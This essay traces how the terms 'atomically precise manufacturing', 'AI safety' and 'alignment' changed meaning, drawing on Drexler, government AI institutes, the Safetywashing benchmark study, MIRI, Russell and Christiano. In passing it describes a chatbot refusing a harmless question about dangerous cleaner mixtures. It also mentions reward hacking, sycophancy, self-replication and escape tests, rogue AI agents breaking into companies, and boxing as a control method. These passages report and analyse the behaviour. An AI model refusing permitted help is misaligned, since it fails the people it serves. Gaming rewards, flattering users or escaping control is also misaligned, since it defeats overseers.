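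Taken literally, this test would rule out Drexler's own factory. He calculated an error rate of possibly one in 10^15, which would still leave about 50 billion mistakes in a kilogram of carbon. The definition is strict only about precision. It doesn't require molecular machines, positional control or any particular quantity, so a team that makes a few flawless molecules in a flask comes closer to meeting it than a working nanofactory would.

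The research the department supported was correspondingly mixed. InterNano, a website for nanomanufacturers, reported that the 2016 call was open to membranes, catalysts, sensors and molecular circuits as well as tools for positional assembly. *AMO's Program in Atomically Precise Manufacturing and Nanocarbon Metals*, a talk by a department official, Kaarsberg, lists molecular assembler tips and tools for building diamond-like structures alongside DNA origami and mixtures of copper and carbon. The Department of Energy's illustrated summary, *Atomically Precise Manufacturing (APM)*, reported that the grants totaled $18.2 million.

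| Who used "APM" | Must the machines be nanoscale? | Must the products be large? | Do microscope tips count? | Does DNA origami count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, 2007 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drexler, 2013 to 2015 | Yes | Yes, eventually | No | No, but it could help make the first machines |
| Open Philanthropy, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Department of Energy, from 2015 | No | No, though large products were the goal | Yes | Yes |

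The department's program looks like a small repetition of what happened to "nanotechnology," except that nobody had to stretch "atomically precise manufacturing" to include microscope tips and DNA. Drexler and his co-editors had included them before there was any money to compete for. Forrest also kept the original goal of developing a range of technologies that could build large atomically precise products, and he funded separate steps toward it. Funding tends to broaden a term, and the clearest sign of that here is the copper and carbon mixtures.

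By 2020 the Department of Energy was reporting its APM projects as part of its contribution to the NNI. Keiper had complained ten years earlier that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. Now a little was going to work with the same name and long-term goal, though all of that work counted as nanotechnology under the size definition anyway. But the whole $18.2 million came to about 1% of what the NNI spent in a single year.

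The meaning of "atomically precise manufacturing" (APM) also loosened outside government. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) includes a chapter on "the current state of APM" that covers DNA origami for medicine, electronic circuits and quantum computing. APM as Drexler defined it in 2013 did not yet exist.

### From "manufacturing" to "fabrication"

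Companies that work on the technology have lately moved away from the word "manufacturing." Zyvex wrote in 2017 that its entire existence rested on a belief in APM. By 2025 its researcher John Randall, who had edited the 2007 roadmap with Drexler, was using the label in the title of his paper *Digital atomic-scale fabrication* (Randall, 2025). The paper gives two examples of technologies that already meet his definition. They are biology and hydrogen depassivation lithography, in which a microscope tip removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface so that other atoms can attach there. "Digital" means that an atom is either in its place or not, just as a bit is either one or zero. None of Drexler's names had mentioned this feature.

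CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, calls its work "atomically precise fabrication." Its staff includes Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two of the best-known advocates of molecular manufacturing. In May 2026 the company announced an experiment that comes closer to Drexler's mechanosynthesis than the xenon letters did. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team stood molecules upright on a silicon surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at the top. They lowered a flat silicon chip onto one of the molecules until the carbon bonded to a spot they had prepared on the chip. When they pulled the chip away, the carbon pair came with it.

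The first transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X and stacked one pair on another to make short chains. In June 2026, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues) reported that a redesigned tool, with a carbon atom in place of its germanium atom, pulled silicon atoms off the chip in all 163 attempts.

The experiments show real control over where bonds form, but "fabrication" describes them better than "manufacturing", which suggests making goods. To put two four-carbon chains side by side, Cowie and colleagues needed four transfers, with success rates between 84% and 97%. If the failures are independent, about 70% of attempts would get through all four. Even at 97% a step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed about one time in 20. The team worked at 4 kelvin, used machines of ordinary size for the positioning,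 and took a new image each time it moved the chip 50 trillionths of a meter closer.

### Drexler's names since 2024

In his newsletter essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler changes his term again, to "atomically precise mass fabrication" (APMF). The word "mass" restores the requirement of bulk production, which the 2007 definition of APM had left out. CBN's experiments are atomically precise fabrication, but only a system that could do the same in bulk would be APMF.

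The essay is about artificial intelligence because programs that predict and design proteins have removed what Drexler considers the main obstacle on the path he sketched in 1981. He also uses a broader term, "generative nanotechnologies," for technologies that make things, as opposed to nanomaterials and other "inert products." He chose this phrase late. An earlier version of the essay, which a reader forwarded to a mailing list, was titled *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*.

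Other people noticed the change. In December 2024, the blog post *Drexler's Nanotech Software* referred to "atomically precise manufacturing (or generative nanotechnology, as he now calls it)." The post marked the launch of MSEP, free software that Drexler supports for designing and simulating molecular machines. In July 2025, *Launching MSEP*, in the magazine Mindplex, used both new names and explained that generative nanotechnologies would extend the effects of generative AI to the physical world.

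"Generative" describes a technology that produces things, but it is also the adjective in "generative AI," which was attracting far more money and attention than nanotechnology ever had. Drexler accused scientists of using "nanotechnology" to benefit from the excitement his work had created. Choosing a fashionable word that fits is much less objectionable than relabeling unrelated research, but it shows why researchers find such words tempting.

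His tone about the word "nanotechnology" has also hardened. In 2003 he recommended following general usage, but in the newsletter essay he writes that the term "got hijacked" to fund research into nanomaterials.

### Precision against recognition

A precise name should let a reader who hasn't seen the definition guess roughly what it covers. The table below shows how much of the technology each name describes on its own.

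| Name | Atomic precision | Control over where molecules react | Molecular machines | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | No | No | No | No |
| Molecular manufacturing | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Zettatechnology | No | No | No | Only a very large number of something |
| Productive nanosystems | No | No | Yes, or at least very small ones | Partly |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
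| Atomically precise mass fabrication | Yes | No | No | Yes |

APM does better than "nanotechnology," which expresses none of the four. APM describes the products and indicates that they are made in quantity. But it doesn't mention machines, and its meaning shifted on that point. The roadmap and the Department of Energy could both include work without nanoscale machines and still use every word of the name correctly. None of the names mentions control over where molecules react.

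In exchange for this partial gain, Drexler gave up a word that people knew. His publisher evidently saw the problem, because the subtitle of *Radical Abundance* is *How a Revolution in Nanotechnology Will Change Civilization*. The University of Groningen's reporter called APM "a cumbersome term" and introduced Drexler as the man who had put nanotechnology on the map. When Drexler spoke about APM at Oxford in January 2014, the Oxford Martin School headlined its report *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions* (2014). Even *Book Review*, whose writer had read the whole book, got the name slightly wrong and called it "Atomic Precision Manufacturing." The reviewer wished Drexler luck with the name but doubted that he would succeed.

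Enthusiasts have been no quicker to change their terms. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* opens by asking what "nanotechnology" brings to mind, and reaches APM only after discussing carbon nanotubes and swarms of robots. Clark (2026), a longtime follower of the subject, announced CBN's result to several mailing lists at the end of May 2026 in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, and capitalized "Nanotechnology" much as Garfinkel had proposed in 1990.

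Repeated renaming also makes earlier work harder to find. A student who searches for "atomically precise manufacturing" will miss the debate with Smalley, which was about "molecular assemblers," the National Research Council's review, which called the same proposal "site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing," and the Ottawa experiments. The changes can also look evasive. A defender may answer an old objection by saying that it applied to molecular nanotechnology and not to APM. That is correct for some objections to free-floating assemblers, but an outsider can't easily tell a correct answer from a change of label made to escape criticism. Open Philanthropy's staff had several conversations with Drexler and still listed how far the old critiques carried over as an open question.

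Despite these drawbacks, the new name gave an official who wanted to support the work a term to use in a call for proposals. If Forrest had asked for proposals in "nanotechnology", he could hardly have expected to receive only the kind he wanted. The name also let Open Philanthropy investigate the risks of one technology without also reviewing the nanoparticles in sunscreen. Both needed a term for a small audience of specialists, who will read a definition, while most of the general public, for whom *Radical Abundance* was written, will not.

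It is too early to say that APM has kept its meaning better than "nanotechnology" did, because it has hardly faced the same pressure. In 2015 few people outside Drexler's circle stood to gain from calling their work APM. The one program that offered money for it attracted a wider range of work than Drexler's definition allows, even though its budget was about a hundredth of nanotechnology's. Drexler has now gone back to putting an adjective in front of the old word, as he did in 1991 with "molecular nanotechnology," and his new term is "generative nanotechnologies."

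## What "AI safety" has come to cover

Like "nanotechnology," "AI safety" is a disputed name that many people want to use. In the 2020s, people used it for keeping robots from injuring workers, preventing human extinction, stopping chatbots from insulting users, and keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

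### Four meanings

Engineers had a meaning for "safety" long before anyone applied the word to AI. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes it as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, citing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and how much of it is acceptable depends on the setting. For example, whether a robot arm is safe depends on whether it works behind a fence or next to people.

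Existential safety means work to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The European Network for AI Safety, a group of researchers and policy experts, used "AI safety" in this sense in 2023, writing that it "is about the safeguarding of humanity from uncontrollable AI scenarios."

The same year, the British government used the word "safety" for everyday harms. In the document introducing its AI Safety Institute, it counted "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" as relevant to safety, along with a system's psychological effects.

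The institute was also concerned with national security. According to Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, it set out to address both the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and the possible loss of human control over a superintelligent system. The institute therefore used "safety" in three of the four senses from the start.

Some researchers would leave misuse out of AI safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. By that definition, it is a security problem when a terrorist tricks a chatbot into helping him.

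### A chatbot that refuses a harmless question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners she should never mix. The chatbot refuses, because her question resembles a request for instructions to make poison gas.

An engineer would ask what the chatbot is for. The refusal is a minor fault if a supermarket offers the chatbot to suggest recipes, but a safety failure if a poison information line uses it, because someone could then mix bleach with ammonia.

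To someone worried about extinction, the refusal hardly matters, since nobody has lost control of anything. But it might still be a useful clue, because the developers wanted the system to refuse dangerous requests and it learned to refuse requests that look dangerous. A similar mismatch could be disastrous in a much more powerful system.

People who work on everyday harms would see the refusal as a side effect of a safety measure and would ask who gets refused most often. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) lists studies in which filters for abusive language and similar measures harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these findings as ethics, even though safety measures had caused the harm.

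For a national security official, the refusal is a false alarm. She might accept thousands of false alarms if the filter also stopped one person who wanted to make a chemical weapon.

If a company hears only that its chatbot has "a safety problem," it can't tell whether to tighten the filter or loosen it.

### Measuring from the engineers' meaning

In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone less powerful. They later applied the word to adults in offices, to messages online, and to acts that were neither repeated nor intentional. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam called this gradual widening in the meaning of words for harm "concept creep." He called the creep horizontal when a word spreads to new kinds of harm, and vertical when it spreads to milder ones.

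Fearnley and Habli argue that in discussions of AI, the meaning of "safety" has expanded both horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to milder ones. They start from the engineering meaning because many researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, industrial standards already use that meaning, and engineers broadly agree on it. Existential risk and systemic injustice, such as racial bias in hiring software, are horizontal additions to that meaning. Concern for users' moods and general mental wellbeing is a vertical addition, because engineers had traditionally counted only severe psychological injury.

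Fearnley and Habli attribute the change mainly to the technology. The control system of a nuclear plant follows fixed rules in a closed setting, so engineers can list most of the ways it could hurt someone. A chatbot talks to millions of people about anything they like, and it can flatter, mislead or upset them. People needed a word for these new dangers, so they broadened the meaning of "safety". Fearnley and Habli therefore reject the idea that the change was random drift, though their account doesn't require anyone to have planned it.

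They don't say whether the change is good or bad overall. One benefit is that, because "safety" can mean many things, developers may have to specify which harms they cover in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The drawbacks are that the term becomes overloaded and people quarrel over it. After an international AI safety summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that governments had stretched the concept to include "pretty much all values under the sun."

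These conclusions depend heavily on where the history starts. Fearnley and Habli follow the word "safety" as it moved from engineering into AI, but the phrase "AI safety" may have a different history. If the people who popularized the phrase were worried about extinction from the beginning, its meaning never shifted toward extinction. The paper's evidence is mostly quotations from 2020 to 2025, which show that all these meanings were in use but not which came first.

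Extinction also fits Haslam's scheme awkwardly. Vertical creep extends a concept only to milder harms. Engineers have always counted death as a central harm, and extinction is death on the largest possible scale, so including it looks like an extension to more severe harm. Fearnley and Habli partly answer this by pointing out that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's ability to create a worthwhile future, which traditional safety engineering did not address.

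### Did someone water the word down?

Other accounts trace AI safety to concern about extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger of superintelligent machines. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, writes that for most of the previous decade a small group used the phrase for largely theoretical catastrophes. People who studied biased algorithms or surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields.

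In the same article, published in March 2024, Yudkowsky accused those people of broadening the term on purpose. He said that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. He also said that most people in the field of AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were now broadening every word for his cause "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts."

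Yudkowsky called this a guess, and the article gives no other evidence of such a plan. People who scorned extinction risk might have wanted to dilute the word, but they could equally have wanted to avoid it because people associated it with extinction.

Alondra Nelson, who had led work on an AI Bill of Rights at the White House, told Albergotti that the term had always covered a mixture of issues. Academic researchers working on safe algorithms came first, she said, then technology companies' "trust and safety" teams, which deal with abuse. Both groups defined safety broadly. In her view, the British narrowed the term in 2023 to technical questions about future systems. The American government kept the broad meaning, which included teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

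Nelson is right that technology companies used the word "safety" to cover everyday abuse. But she didn't show that the teams handling it called their work "AI safety," which is the usage Yudkowsky was complaining about. She also made the British position sound narrower than it was, since the institute's founding document mentioned bias and discrimination.

The AI researcher David Krueger gives a third account in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. Krueger has long worked on existential safety and was a founding research director at the British institute. He writes that people worried about extinction took up "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable, and broadened it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five technical problems. A researcher could study one of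 them, reward hacking, without having any opinion about extinction. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

According to Krueger, the strategy partly succeeded, and people then popularized the term "existential safety" to fight the dilution. His fellow research director at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. Others turned to "alignment," which Krueger described in his 2021 thesis as more specific and, by then, more popular.

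If Krueger is right, Yudkowsky's side started to broaden the term years before the people he accused did. But this is one insider's recollection, and it explains only how the term came to cover ordinary engineering problems. It probably came to cover bias through the AI companies, which needed rules for what their products would say after ChatGPT appeared. Krueger notes that racial and gender bias were major targets of the early safety work on language models. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team. A reorganization like that can bring ethics under the heading of safety even if no one is trying to hurt another cause.

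The two groups still rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. They sorted the papers by keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics, so the figure depends partly on which words they chose for each.

By 2026, researchers who study present harms were complaining that the term "AI safety" was too narrow. Silva used language models to help sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, deliberately applying the narrow definition common at leading AI companies. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Silva argues that such a definition determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe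 and whose counts only as bias.

Some of that difference follows from the sorting rules, as Silva acknowledges, because they classed most work on social bias as ethics. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave as intended. Researchers often justify such work as a way to prevent catastrophe eventually, so the 1.3% figure understates their interest in preventing it. But most of these papers were not directly about Yudkowsky's concern or Nelson's.

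### Two institutes drop the word

On February 14, 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." Kyle said its work "won't change."

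Ten days later, in a statement to UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on," and that his department handled bias through other programs. This is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which had listed bias and discrimination. Either the institute dropped that part of its original job, or it had never done much of it.

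The change drew criticism. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had asked the government in 2023 to define AI safety broadly. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the agency's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory.

The AI Security Institute added a team on criminal misuse but kept its research on existential safety, and it still studies whether AI systems can copy themselves or escape human control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The institute also pays outside researchers to work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems," according to *Our priority research areas*.

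Some of the AI Security Institute's work fits its new name poorly. In April 2026 it published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The next month it announced a partnership with Microsoft to strengthen "frontier AI safety," still using the old word for its work.

The American change went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on June 3 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained about the use of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators.

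Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop described the center's main role as more or less the same, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

Both readings fit the center's list of tasks. The center would still test models under voluntary agreements with companies. But in 2024 Albergotti had described a mandate that ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, while the new list concentrated on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and did not include privacy, jobs or loss of human control. The center would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose what the department considered unnecessary regulation by other governments.

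By November 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The name matches President Trump's campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the federal government has adopted the change. Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" at a briefing about a nationwide halt to flights.

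It has become hard to tell what the American center does. PBS News reported that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies. The next month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework.

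Krueger gives a reason for the renaming that neither government stated. He writes that the Trump administration and people in the technology industry treated "AI safety" as a form of "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about jobs, weapons and extinction, and that this led to some rebranding as "AI security." In March 2024, someone at a White House advisory committee meeting had already told Albergotti that "AI safety" might become synonymous with "woke AI." The British promise not to focus on bias and the American complaint about censorship both fit this explanation but don't prove it.

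### Safetywashing

While the governments were dropping the word, companies still had reasons to use it. "Safetywashing" means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it mainly does something else, such as making a model more capable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that companies could mislead people this way.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for safety tests that make it easy to present gains in general ability as progress on safety. They combined the results of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single score for each model's general ability, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by general ability and by their results on each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were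 identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
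| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four tests in the table tracked general ability more closely than many tests designed to measure it. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety. The two tests of bias were much less open to this. Ren and several of the others work at the Center for AI Safety, which concentrates on catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to favor tests of bias.

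The study shows that some tests make safetywashing easy, but it doesn't show how often companies deliberately mislead people. It says that Google DeepMind reported one bias test as a safety measure even though the test's correlation with general ability was 76.8%. That could have been an honest mistake. The models it tested, such as Llama 3, are also far weaker than those of 2026, so the correlations may have changed.

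A test whose scores correlate with general ability may still measure safety. If a more capable medical chatbot recommends fewer fatal doses, an engineer would call it safer. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by defining AI safety *research* as work on goals that experiments can separate from general progress. Under their definition, a problem is no longer a topic for safety research once ordinary progress solves it, even though the danger was real.

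Engineers have a related complaint. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which the security company Trail of Bits first published in 2023, argues that AI developers treat a system as safe if it does what they intended. But a delivery robot can follow its planned route and still hit a child. Safety engineers have to look for such hazards and reduce them even when the system meets its specification.

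Silva's newer count suggests that AI researchers seldom look for hazards in actual use. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from systems in operation. The field therefore depends heavily on the general kind of evidence that Ren and colleagues found unreliable. Silva did not repeat the correlation tests, so the count doesn't show that the papers were safetywashing.

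### Definitions in 2026

The leading AI companies mostly define safety in terms of catastrophic risks. According to Silva, their published safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each framework sets levels of model ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold a model back. Most set no such level for discrimination. The exceptions Silva found are Nvidia, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale," and Cohere, which covers harm in ordinary use.

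Some lawmakers have taken a similar approach. A California law signed in September 2025 defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The European Union's AI Act also covers much smaller harms. It forbids some manipulative systems if they are likely to cause a person physical or psychological harm.

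*The International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, also a broader list than the companies usually give. Campaigners for an even broader meaning have kept the word "safety" too. Silva, for example, did the 2026 study on a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment, and says nobody can assure it without considering the intended use.

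Safety engineers object to high harm thresholds because the same fault can cause a small accident one day and a large one the next, so they normally record a hazard before anyone gets hurt. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses a definition that counts only "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths," and asks whether a system with the wrong goal becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches that level. Under the companies' usual triggers, a chatbot that wouldn't say which cleaners are dangerous to mix would not count as a safety problem, even if several of its users were hospitalized.

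## The competing meanings of "alignment"

Aligning an AI system roughly means making its goals or behavior match what people want. "What people want" can mean one user's instructions, a company's policy or the interests of all humanity, and researchers have never agreed on which of these an aligned system should follow. Krueger recalled that some people who worried about extinction started using "alignment" after "AI safety" had come to cover ordinary engineering problems.

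### "Friendly AI" and "the control problem"

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the history *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The following June, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" for the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, by systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. (The document opens with praise from Drexler, then chairman of the Foresight Institute.)

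Yudkowsky wrote that "Friendly AI" referred to behavior that a person would roughly call friendly, and did not imply any particular design, such as copying the human instinct for friendship. He admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty accounts of what that behavior was. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition," in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and then combine their wishes fairly. His project therefore included both getting an AI to pursue a goal and deciding what the goal should be.

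The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a different name, "the control problem," in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compared the builders of a very intelligent machine to an employer whose agent may not serve the employer's interests. The builders could try to give the machine the right goals. They could also confine it to a secure computer, which researchers call boxing.

Several people disliked Bostrom's phrase. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) thought it sounded as if a rocket were already pointed in a bad direction and its builders had to wrestle with it. He also disliked "AI safety" because it made safety seem like an addition to the real work. He pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down.

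### Russell, MIRI and the new word

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, wrote in November 2014 about "the value alignment problem." He wanted researchers to build intelligence that was "provably aligned with human values." In an essay on Edge, he explained that a machine can get better at achieving its goal without making decisions that are better for people. If its only goal is to make paper clips, greater intelligence will just let it turn more of the world into paper clips.

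Russell suggested that machines could learn people's goals by watching them. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn that its owner wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. It should also learn that an English owner may want tea. An open letter he drafted in January 2015 put the aim more simply: "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015).

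MIRI changed its vocabulary at about the same time. In the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that drafts of the institute's research plan used "Friendly AI" on October 23, 2014, and "aligned AI" by November 20. He recalled that Russell had suggested the term to MIRI before anyone used it publicly. MIRI left out "value" because it didn't want people to think the whole problem was teaching values to a machine.

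Another participant in the discussion then asked Russell, who said he had not coined the name. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a researcher who writes as davidad instead traces the term to Russell's November essay and says Bensinger picked it up there. Both events happened within the same few weeks, so the dates don't show who was first. Shapiro and Shachter had already used "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper.

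MIRI's 2014 report on its plan, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein), called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals." It listed three challenges: building a system that pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the system helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Like "Friendly AI," the new word therefore covered both choosing goals and getting a machine to pursue them.

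Yudkowsky used "AI alignment" even more broadly, for all research on how to develop advanced AI "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world." This included the debate over how quickly an AI might gain new abilities. His page on the term dates from March 2015, but the earliest evidence for this wording is an edit from January 2017.

Bensinger later concluded that Russell and MIRI had misunderstood each other. In his account, Russell used "alignment" to mean giving AI good goals that deferred to people, while MIRI used it to mean getting good results by any technical method that worked, including boxing and limits on what the AI could do. Nate Soares, who had led MIRI, read this account and said it didn't quite match his memory.

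MIRI didn't keep to one meaning either. Soares's 2017 talk, published by MIRI as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, was about aligning AI with "operators' goals," which need not be beneficial. Russell went back to "control" and put it in the subtitle of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he said that nobody he knew in alignment wanted to install one universal set of human values in a machine.

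### Christiano's narrower definition

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the methods for training AI on human feedback, had been writing about "AI control." In 2017 Bensinger objected to that name in an email discussion and suggested "AI alignment" instead. Christiano agreed and renamed his blog. At first he too used the word broadly. *AI alignment topics*, his note for people seeking research grants, defined it as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests."

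In April 2018 he published a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. More knowledge would make the assistant more useful, but not more aligned.

Suppose an assistant buys apples for his employer because he believes she likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned, because he was trying to get her what she wanted, though he was wrong about her tastes. By the same reasoning, an aligned AI doesn't need to know what is morally right. If its operator wanted it to find out, it would try, but it might fail.

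This definition separates motive from ability, but Christiano called it "extremely imprecise." It is hard to say what an AI system is trying to do. Christiano rejected defining this as whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for having many descendants, and most people don't try to have as many as possible. He thought "what the operator wants" was even harder to define.

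The definition also doesn't specify why the AI is trying. It might share its operator's goals, or it might cooperate only because it gets something in return, as an employee works for wages. The second kind of AI could stop helping once it no longer needed what it was getting.

By December 2021, when he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano was calling his sense "intent alignment" when he wanted to be specific.

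### Wei Dai's objection

Christiano adopted the longer name after an argument with Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital money. When Christiano's 2018 post ran again in a series, Dai wrote that MIRI and others had already been using "AI alignment" more broadly. If someone called alignment the most urgent problem in the world, a listener could no longer tell which problem they meant.

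Dai also objected to what the narrow definition left out. The researcher Rohin Shah had praised the definition for dividing the work into motivation and competence. Developers would first get an AI to try to help, and then make it good at helping. Shah thought motivation was more urgent, because a well-meaning but incompetent AI would probably make small mistakes and was much less likely to cause extinction.

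Dai thought some of the problems Shah had assigned to competence were just as urgent. A well-meaning AI might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral judgment couldn't keep up. It might also produce wrong but extremely persuasive arguments about ethics. Dai felt that every time he used "alignment" in Christiano's sense, he was implicitly agreeing that such problems mattered less.

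Christiano conceded that people shouldn't use definitions to set research priorities, and regretted having said in his post that the problems he excluded were much less urgent. But he thought MIRI's 2014 definition was basically the same as his, and that almost all of MIRI's research would count as alignment under either one.

He also argued that Yudkowsky's definition was too broad. Work on prediction would count as alignment, because an AI that predicts the world better should usually produce better outcomes. Research on AI ethics, or on making AI more capable, would also count if it turned out to help. In a later discussion Christiano wrote that people who define the word this broadly "cannot complain about linguistic drift" when others use it for anything at all.

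Dai was right that a broader use of "alignment" came first. Christiano at first doubted the date of Yudkowsky's page, but accepted it after looking again. He still denied that the word had ever had one clear meaning, and the record supports him on that, since MIRI's own uses varied.

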